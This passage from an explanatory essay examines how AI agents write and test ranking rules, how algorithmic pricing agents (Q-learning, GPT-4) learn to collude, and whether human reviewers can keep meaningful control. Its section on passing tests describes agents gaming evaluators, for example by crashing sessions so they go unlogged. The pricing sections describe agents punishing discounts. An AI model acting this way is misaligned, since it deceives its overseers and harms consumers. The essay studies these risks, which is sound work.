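The August release supplied the missing weights, so a reader could do the last step by hand. Using only the weights for a reply (5) and a like (0.5), the holiday photograph from the toy formula scores 5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 0.3, and the political post scores 5 × 15% + 0.5 × 10% = 0.8. The reader can see that the political post scores higher because of its predicted replies. But the code doesn't explain why the model predicted 15%, because that number comes from the model's learned weights.

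X's treatment of paying subscribers shows how a rule can become harder to read. In 2023, anyone who found the right lines of code could read the multipliers that boosted subscribers' posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that by September 2025 these boosts had disappeared or remained only in code that no longer ran. But the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input. It might have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status. X's description from January 2026 still lists verification status among the details the system attaches to each post.

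Researchers can test a model even when they cannot read it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest comparing the model's scores for similar posts with the poster's subscription switched on and off. This test requires the actual production model. Its results would apply only to the posts and model version tested, but they would still be more useful than a printout of the weights.

### Which kind of opacity applies?

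Each of Burrell's three sources of opacity affects code, written instructions and learned weights differently.

| Form of rule | Secrecy | Lack of skill | Scale and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Hides key values from outsiders but not from the company's engineers | Keeps out most users | Slight for one line, serious for a whole platform |
| Written instructions | Affects unpublished prompts and the developer's own instructions | Hardly a problem for the text | Lies in the model that interprets the text |
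| Learned weights | Usually serious, because companies rarely release production models | Keeps out everyone but specialists | Remains even with full access |

Lack of skill is probably becoming less of an obstacle. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace connections in X's code, then checked every claim themselves. A user with no training in programming could ask a language model to explain YouTube's new factor and get a reasonable answer, though no such tool could recover the floor that Google left out.

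Readable code also becomes hard to review when there is enough of it. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer examined has about 615,000 lines, so they worked backwards from the finished feed to find what produced it. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had not released. One was the set of production values for 30 ranking weights. The published code set all 30 to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero.

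Bekavac and Mayer's method could still verify some specific claims. Grok can label a post's political leaning, but according to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations. They found nothing in the released ranking system that used the label, though they could not rule out that an unreleased system did.

They also found traces of rules that X seems to have abandoned, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. These filters were in files left over from 2023, and nothing in the newer feed called them, but a reader who searched the code for "competitor" could easily conclude that X was suppressing its rivals' posts.

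## How do machine-written rules go wrong?

A person may understand every line of a bad rule and still approve it. Automated checks can catch coding errors, such as the data field that an AgentX agent invented, but they help less with a rule that runs as intended and scores well in tests but harms the people it affects.

### The best score is partly luck

A company that tests a hundred formulas and keeps the one with the highest score should expect that formula to do less well with real users than it did in the test. The formula is probably better than most of the others, but lucky measurement errors probably also raised its score.

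A simple model shows how much worse to expect. Suppose each candidate's score on the proxy metric is:

proxy = value + noise

Value is how much the candidate would really improve the target metric, and noise is the error in the quick measurement. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and they are independent of each other. A candidate's expected value is then:

expected value = proxy × σv² / (σv² + σe²)

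Here σv² is the variance of the candidates' true values and σe² is the variance of the noise. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

Suppose the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. If one unit is the standard deviation of the true values, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Its expected true value is half of that, about 1.8.

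A larger search finds better candidates, but their scores also overstate their quality more. The best of 1,000 would look 4.6 units better than average and be about 2.3 units better. A poor proxy lowers the quality of the chosen candidate more than a small search does. If the noise had nine times the variance of the true values, the best of 100 would look 7.9 units better than average but be only 0.8 units better.

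The winner is still well above average, and in this model, testing more candidates never makes the expected result worse. A company that knows roughly how noisy its proxy is can multiply the winner's score by the fraction to get a realistic forecast.

### When the proxy rewards the wrong thing

That reassurance holds only if the noise is independent of what the candidate does. It fails if a candidate can raise its score by doing something the company does not want.

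Suppose one of the 100 formulas promotes videos with long, silent endings, which people leave running while they do something else. It scores 6 on a proxy that counts long watches, but its true value is −1. Luck would give one of the other 99 formulas a score that high in only about one in a thousand searches, so the search would almost always select this formula. The equation above would predict a true value of +3.

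Agents are more likely to encounter such a candidate simply because they try more ideas. If one proposal in 1,000 had a flaw of this kind, engineers who run five experiments a week would have a 23% chance of encountering at least one in a year. At 100 experiments a week, the rate Wang and colleagues estimate for YouTube's agents, the chance would be over 99%.

Engagement (clicks, replies, viewing time and the like) is the most widely used proxy on social media, and there is evidence that it sometimes differs from what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse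 about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected for them. The study audited posts, so it does not show how using a different feed for months would change people's lives or opinions.

A smaller study suggests that engagement can be a worse guide to people's preferences than chance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to suit themselves, and the researchers compared the results with a feed ranked to maximise engagement, using a measure of similarity that gave most weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Even if engagement were only a noisy measure of their preferences, their feeds should have resembled it more than random ones did. The difference necessarily shrank further down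 the lists, because both feeds drew on the same limited pool of posts.

But what people say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it could have side effects. Milli and colleagues modelled such a ranking and found that it contained less angry and partisan content but potentially more content that agreed with users' existing views. The young adults' feeds, however, exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement feed did, which the researchers suggest may be partly because 30% of the people they interviewed were political independents.

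To address this problem, YouTube's engineers give their fast agent a record of earlier candidates that did well on stored data and then failed with users, and the agent uses this record to avoid similar ideas. This should help when a proxy diverges from the north star metric. But if the north star metric itself rewards something users would regret, the record will steer the agent towards more of it.

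### Some winning tests are false

Live tests are also noisy. Suppose a platform runs 100 A/B tests, ten on real improvements and 90 on changes that do nothing. Each test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. At the usual two-sided 5% threshold, a useless change has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial and a 2.5% chance of looking harmful.

real wins = 10 × 0.80 = 8

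false wins = 90 × 0.025 = 2.25

More than a fifth of the apparent improvements are therefore false, even though each test has only a 2.5% chance of producing a false win. The proportion depends heavily on how many of the changes are real improvements. If only two of the 100 were, the company should expect 1.6 real wins and 2.45 false ones.

Kuaishou's three-week trial of AgentX also included 100 live experiments, and ten of the changes tested qualified for a full rollout. If all 100 changes had been useless, two or three would still have qualified by chance, so most of the ten were probably real improvements. On the same assumptions about statistical power, about two of the ten would be false positives.

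One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests it becomes 0.05%. This removes almost all false wins but also most of the real ones, because small improvements rarely produce such strong evidence. Repeating the winning tests on fresh data works much better here. About ten changes would need a second test, and a useless change would have to pass both tests by chance.

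| Method | Expected real wins | Expected false wins |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% threshold | 8 | 2.25 |
| One test with the Bonferroni correction | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| One test at 5%, then a repeat at 5% | 6.4 | 0.06 |

The repeat also gives a fairer estimate of each gain's size. The first estimate is usually too high, for the same reason that the best of 100 proxy scores is too high. The second doesn't have this bias because the company did not use it to pick the winners.

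Wang and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for YouTube's launches and mention no correction for the number of tests. Some of their results are strong enough that a correction would hardly matter. The new reward factor raised the surface-level metric by 0.17%, with an interval of 0.13% to 0.22%, which a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would widen to roughly 0.1% to 0.25%. The factor's YouTube-level gain of 0.05% is less secure, because the same correction would lower the bottom of its interval to about zero.

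Frequent checking adds to the problem. YouTube's slow agent reviews its live experiments every day. If a company checks a change that has no effect ten times during a test, and stops as soon as the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, the chance that the change will wrongly appear to help or hurt rises from 5% to about 19%. The company can avoid this by using statistical methods that allow for repeated checks, or by waiting until a fixed end date to judge the result. Wang and colleagues do not say which rule YouTube uses for its final decisions.

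When an experiment wrongly shows that a change worked, and the change in fact had no effect, users suffer little harm, but the result can lead agents that learn from past experiments to pursue dozens of similar ideas.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also satisfy the evaluator without doing its task. If YouTube's engineers judged new reward functions by the ranking model's prediction error, which they do not, the reward agent could propose a function that gave every session one point. The error would fall to zero, but the model would learn nothing about which videos people value.

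Other loopholes are harder to foresee. Suppose an app has 900 sessions of 20 minutes each on new phones and 100 sessions of 5 minutes each on old phones, so the average is 18.5 minutes. An agent then writes code that makes the app crash on the old phones, and the crashed sessions are never logged. The average rises to 20 minutes, an apparent gain of 8%. A test that counted every user assigned to the new version, including those with no recorded session, would reveal the loss.

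The agent may have written the faulty code by accident, without intending to cheat. The evaluator would still keep it because the score went up, and later proposals would then build on it. This makes the fault different from an ordinary bug, which nothing in particular keeps in place.

Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach, as in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, stops an agent from changing its own scores, but it does not remove loopholes already in the test. A live test offers more protection, because a formula that works only on stored logs should fail with real users. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of their agents' candidates, if any, did well on stored data by exploiting a loophole, so their paper does not show how common the problem is at YouTube.

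### Pricing programs that learned to punish discounts

Sometimes a rule does exactly what its owner asked but harms other people. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, which sellers on online marketplaces often leave to software. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, over a third of the sellers had automated their prices.

The concern is collusion, in which competitors keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate against a discount. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers, whose products cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns about 0.08 per period. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each earns 0.20. But if one seller then cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34, while the other three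 earn only 0.08 each. High prices are therefore unstable unless something makes the discount unprofitable.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover retaliation by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. After every period it updates one entry:

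new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95 in the main experiments. Each of the two sellers' programs had 15 possible prices and stored both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 situations and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the ones with the highest estimates. They had no information about demand and could not communicate, and their only instruction was to earn profit.

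The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, average profit ranged from 70% to 90%, and was 85% in the setting they studied most closely. Average profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still far above the competitive level.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since badly trained programs might not have learned that discounts are profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to around 1.54. In most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The retaliation made the discount unprofitable more than 95% of the time, and in the example above it reduced the discounter's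 long-run profit by 3% to 4%.

When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, which gave the programs little reason to avoid retaliation, profit fell to 16% on their scale, and the coarse grid of prices could account for as much as 12 points of that. The programs could evidently learn to compete when that was the best strategy.

No engineer wrote the rule about punishing discounts. It exists only as a pattern in thousands of learned numbers, so a reviewer would not find it in the code. The company set profit as the goal, and the rule raised profit at its customers' expense.

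### Language models as sellers

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

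The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second stated that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first prompt consistently answered yes when asked whether pricing below the competitor would increase sales. The difference therefore came from what the prompt emphasised, and a manager could easily write the first version without thinking of collusion.

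The agents' written plans suggested that they set high prices to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound earlier sessions, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent continue. The agent then set higher prices than it had the first time. The researchers report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

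### Does this happen in real markets?

The main objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs take too long to settle. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 97 years to reach that number, and one that changed it every five minutes would take eight. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but add that prices start to rise much earlier.

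*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives one reason for the delay. A program cannot learn to collude with a rival that is still choosing prices at random, because such a rival does not punish discounts. Learning to collude becomes possible only once the rival has mostly stopped experimenting.

*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, also objects that competitors in the simulations all commit to the same Q-learning program with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative rule the researchers tried earned more. Real firms would almost have to agree to do this, and such an agreement would be an ordinary cartel. The paper concludes that competition authorities do not yet have reason to be especially suspicious of pricing software, unless firms use it to carry out an agreement or design it to collude.

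The objection about time largely doesn't apply to language models, because they are trained before they are put to use. It is less clear whether the objection about similarity applies, and two recent studies support different answers.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two agents told to care about long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent had a short time horizon, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program left prices between 2% and 8% above the competitive level. Three identical agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Pairing models of different sizes made little difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

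Lee mixed models from four companies, using each company's cheapest version. When all four sellers in a market used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, since their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, and adding Claude tended to lower them.

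The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals and information, while Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and varied the supplier of the model. Both studies found fairly weak collusion among four DeepSeek sellers. Competition may therefore depend as much on which models firms choose as on whether they choose different ones. Neither study provides much evidence about markets in which human managers can override the software.

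The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting the software raised margins at stations with competitors but not at local monopolies. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 28% in two-station markets where both adopted it.

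This is the pattern one would expect if the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a monopolist should have benefited too. But the researchers did not know which stations used the software, and had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They used decisions made at company headquarters to correct for the fact that stations choose whether to adopt the software. It is also impossible to tell from margins whether a program learned to keep prices high or a person designed it to match competitors. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, margins rose over a couple of years, far sooner than the simulations would predict. The petrol data are therefore good reason to worry about pricing software, but weaker evidence that real programs have taught themselves to collude.

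### What short A/B tests miss

The petrol stations also illustrate a general weakness of A/B tests. The harm appeared only when both stations in a pair used the software, so a test that gave it to one station in each pair would have found no change in margins. The test's designers might then have concluded that the software was harmless.

An A/B test assumes that changing one user's version does not affect anyone else, and on a social network this is often false. If a new formula is tested on 1% of users and makes them angrier, some of their angry replies will reach people in the comparison group. The test will then understate the harm, because the comparison group is worse off too. A small test can also mislead because creators have little reason to change their posts for 1% of the audience, but may start writing more provocative ones once everyone's feed rewards them.

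The same problem can make a useless change look valuable. Suppose advertisers have a fixed daily budget of €100, and a new formula chooses the ads for half the users. The formula uses up the money faster, so €60 goes on those users and €40 on the others. The test shows 50% more spending with the new formula, but total spending will still be €100 when everyone gets it.

Slow effects are easy to miss simply because the test ends too soon. Suppose a change immediately makes people watch 1% more but also causes an extra 0.5% of users to leave each month. After two weeks, total viewing is up by about 0.7%. After two months the gain is gone, and after a year viewing is down by about 5%. A company could detect this by keeping a small group on the old version for a year, but agents that test a hundred ideas a week would have produced thousands more changes by then, and it would be hard to tell which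 of them drove people away.

An average can hide losses in a small group. A gain of 0.05%, about the size of the YouTube-level gain from the new reward factor, could mean that everyone benefited slightly, or that 99% of users gained 0.15% while the other 1% lost 10%. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' results suggests that the second case happened, but the two published metrics could not rule it out.

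YouTube could look for such losses by analysing groups separately. A loss of 10% would be obvious if someone examined the right group. Smaller losses would be much harder to see, because the margin of error for a group with 1% of the users is about ten times as wide as the margin for all users. An overall margin of ±0.03 percentage points would become about ±0.3, enough to hide a loss of 0.2%. Checking 100 groups would also bring back the problem of false results, because two or three would appear to suffer by chance alone.

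## Can human reviewers keep meaningful control?

Automated tests would miss many of these failures, so companies rely on people to catch them. An engineer at YouTube reviews the results of live tests, and someone at Kuaishou approves each rollout. Whether these people control the outcome depends on what they can find out, what they can change and how many decisions they face in a week.

### Tracking and tracing

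In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that having a person in the process is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in a decision without controlling it. They write mainly about autonomous weapons but apply the idea to automated decisions in general. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

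A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One example of a system that fails this condition is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new photographs correctly, but only by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

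A feed formula can fail in the same way as the classifier that tracked snow. Suppose a company wants to recommend videos that people are glad to have watched, but its formula rewards minutes watched. If viewers began to regret half of what they saw but watched for just as long, the company would no longer have a reason to recommend the videos they regretted. The formula would still rank those videos exactly as before, because it tracks minutes.

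The reasons can belong to anyone involved, including designers and lawmakers, and they need not be good. If the company only wanted more minutes, the same formula would track its reasons well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They also accept that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant may disagree about whether a system is under control.

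Tracing requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The paper describes a case in which no single person meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

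This could easily happen at a platform. The engineer who wrote an agent's prompt may know that the agent sometimes misreads the logs, while the manager who approves the launch accepts responsibility for it but assumes someone has checked the logs.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the individual supervisor needs. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they list four conditions:

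- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to pay attention, make a decision and carry it out
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus the right intentions. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and someone supervising a system that could hurt a person within seconds needs to meet them more fully than someone supervising a system that suggests songs.

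Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to launch a ranking factor that an agent has written and tested for two weeks. The engineer receives a page of metrics showing that watch time is up by 0.07%, the number of active users is unchanged, and abuse reports are up by 0.4%, within the 1% limit. The agent's explanation of the change and its recommendation to launch appear below the metrics.

The engineer has causal power if a rejection stops the launch. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A rejection would be close to a pseudo-option if the agent could submit a slightly different version every day until somebody approved one. Even a real veto comes too late to protect the users who were in the two-week test.

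An experiment suggests that lacking a meaningful choice also affects how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. Because these are feelings, the result does not show that people without a choice would have been worse at preventing a crash. But an engineer who believes that a veto will change nothing has little reason to study the proposal.

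Epistemic access is the engineer's weakest point. The page does not show whether the extra abuse reports are spread evenly across the service or all come from one small group of users. The engineer could find out by breaking down the results by user group, and could also read the formula, but only with access to the data and enough time. The agent's explanation is of limited help because the agent also proposed the change.

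Self-control can be difficult even for someone sitting at a desk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose mind wanders because so little happens. A reviewer's mind could wander in a similar way by the thirtieth page of small positive numbers.

The engineer's intentions depend partly on the employer. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must hire the strongest applicants and also prevent unfair hiring, duties that can conflict. An engineer whose bonus depends on the number of launches can face a similar conflict. Making people explain their decisions can encourage care, but if only a rejection requires a written report, approval becomes the easier choice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight work motivating and satisfying, which may improve people's intentions. Even so, designers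 may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest from doing the job badly.

Giving the engineer a veto and a page of averages therefore falls well short of what either account requires. The engineer knows that others may blame them for the launch but is in no position to understand its effects, so the tracing condition fails unless someone else at the company meets it.

### The trouble with reliable systems

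Supervision also becomes harder as the system improves, because a supervisor who rarely finds a fault comes to expect none and checks less carefully. Psychologists have studied this complacency for decades, first in settings such as aircraft cockpits. Experts are as prone to it as beginners, and it tends to get worse when the supervisor has other work to do.

Inattentive supervision is most dangerous when a system is very reliable but not perfect. Supervisors stay alert when a system is unreliable, and a system that almost never fails, such as an automatic gearbox, hardly needs a supervisor. An agent whose proposals are usually sound falls between the two.

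Sterz and colleagues discuss a related tendency, automation bias, in which people rely on a system's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves. They point out that it is rational to spend less time checking something that usually works. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 proposals are sound and one is harmful. An engineer who approves all 100 without reading them makes 99 correct decisions. A more careful colleague who catches the harmful one but mistakenly rejects five sound ones makes only 95. The careful engineer looks worse when judged by the number of correct decisions, even though approving the harmful proposal might have done far more damage than rejecting the five sound ones.

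Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at noticing them later, but they also report that such measures have had inconsistent benefits.

Reviewers can fail for reasons other than complacency. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and better than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether the computer is right. She also noted that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, so an engineer who has not written a ranking change for two years may no longer be a good judge of one.

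### Oversight of individual decisions

Governments have relied heavily on human oversight when they use algorithms to make decisions about individuals. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, another 14 emphasised that officials should use discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

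Green's first criticism is that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. A ban on fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve every result without checking it. Letting people overrule an algorithm works badly because they are poor at judging when it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

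Human reviewers can fail by overriding an algorithm as well as by deferring to it too much. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. Their discretion also added a new source of unfairness, because they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

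The seven stricter policies do not define "meaningful", but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works and must consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges are already free to disagree with algorithms and often use that freedom badly, and that each of the three requirements is either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet.

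Green's second criticism is that requiring oversight that does not work gives governments a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and lets the agencies that buy them, and the companies that sell them, avoid blame. He would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate, show that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green mentions a county in Pennsylvania where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues cite other studies in which operators caught a system's mistakes. Green's review is also several years old and covers mostly government decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers who supervise ranking agents.

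### Reviewing a rule instead of a case

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular decision. People at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou instead review a rule that will make millions of decisions.

Reviewing every feed individually would take too many people to be practical. If ten million users each open an app five times a day, the software orders 50 million feeds a day. At ten seconds per feed, reviewing them would take about 139,000 hours a day, or more than 17,000 people working eight-hour shifts. But one engineer could spend a week reviewing the formula that orders all those feeds, and could stop a bad formula before it reached most users.

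Each kind of review can reveal problems that the other misses. Suppose a platform suspends any account that posts more than 50 links in a day. An engineer might reasonably approve this rule to reduce spam. Only someone who reviewed an individual suspension would discover that the account belonged to a volunteer posting flood warnings. But that person would not know whether the rule had wrongly suspended one account or ten thousand.

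Mistakes also have different consequences. A moderator who wrongly upholds a suspension harms one user, while an engineer who approves a bad rule harms everyone it affects. But the engineer can run experiments, consult colleagues and take several days to decide, which a moderator with a long queue can't do. Green's evidence therefore doesn't show that reviewing rules is hopeless, though engineers may still be affected by the same tendency to trust a reliable system.

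### What happened when code doubled

The closest well-documented equivalent is code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes before they become part of a product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that have been added to the product's code.

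The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of the increase, since developers chose when and how much to use it. After adjusting for company-wide changes, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

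The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still received human approval without a comment. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

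These percentages, combined with the growth in volume, roughly show what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so human review did not collapse. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

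This had little visible effect on the company's basic quality measures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider essentially unchanged. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature.

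These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the merge rate is a weak measure of code quality, because lenient reviewers will merge bad code too. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, and the figures also leave out service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

Revert rates would be even less informative for ranking changes. A programming error often breaks something, and someone complains. But nobody would have an obvious reason to undo a formula that raises average watch time while making a small group of users unhappy.

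The study also does not prove that reviewers became careless. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the problems. After June 2025, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments, adjusted for size, than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but the number of rounds of review did not change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written pull requests, however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. When people do review AI-written code, they seem to give it at least as much attention as other code.

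The larger risk is that nobody reviews the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically lower for AI-written pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so relatively few prolific contributors may have caused it.

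The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents cannot explain the whole gap between this group and other developers. The study is observational, but its findings are consistent with the idea that people who produce far more code than their colleagues can read stop waiting for review.

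Reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments autonomously. This saves time, but reviewers may then know one model's work mostly through another model's summary. If both models miss the same problem, the reviewer is unlikely to find it.

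### The reviewer's week

YouTube's agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week. If an engineer spent 20 minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 33 hours, most of one person's working week. Twenty minutes is only enough to read the page of metrics and perhaps the code. Breaking down the results by group, checking for missing data and asking a colleague about an odd number could easily take two hours. At that rate, 100 experiments would take 200 hours, the full working week of five engineers.

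YouTube could easily afford five more salaries to have every experiment reviewed properly. But that would give up much of the saving that automation was meant to bring. The number of experiments could also rise again, and at 1,000 a week the company would need 50 engineers reviewing them full-time.

A company can also reduce reviewers' workload by having them review fewer changes. Kuaishou's three-week trial of AgentX shows how much that workload depends on the stage at which people step in.

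| What people review | Changes per week | Hours at 20 minutes each | Hours at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every idea | 125 | 42 | 249 |
| Every change tested on users | 33 | 11 | 67 |
| Every change that qualifies for a full rollout | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A reviewer who checked only the last group could spend two hours on each change and finish within a day, or ten hours on each and finish within the week. These changes could affect every user, so reviewing them is the best use of a single reviewer's time.

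Reviewing only the best-scoring changes also has drawbacks. By the time of the review, the other 30 or so changes have already run on live users without such a review. The reviewer never sees a proposal that would have helped users but scored badly in the company's tests. The good scores also make the remaining changes harder to judge impartially. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's verdict first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, and they suggest having the person form an opinion before seeing the verdict. For example, a reviewer could read the formula and write down who might lose from it before looking at the results.

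### Control through goals and limits

Engineers might keep control without reviewing every change. Wang and colleagues expect agents to take over improving YouTube's models while engineers focus on guardrails, ethical constraints and the system's long-term vision.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about weapons. Some insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others reply that commanders can stay in control by planning properly, even if nobody takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that commanders can exercise control in advance and from a distance. But they deny that following an official procedure is enough, because the commander must also understand what the weapon will do.

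A well-chosen goal can do more than many reviews. The weights that Meta's engineers gave to clicks and later behaviour affected how their search-suggestion agent judged every candidate it tested. If the engineers had kept the earlier goal of predicting clicks, they could have reviewed every candidate carefully and still been choosing among changes optimised for the wrong goal.

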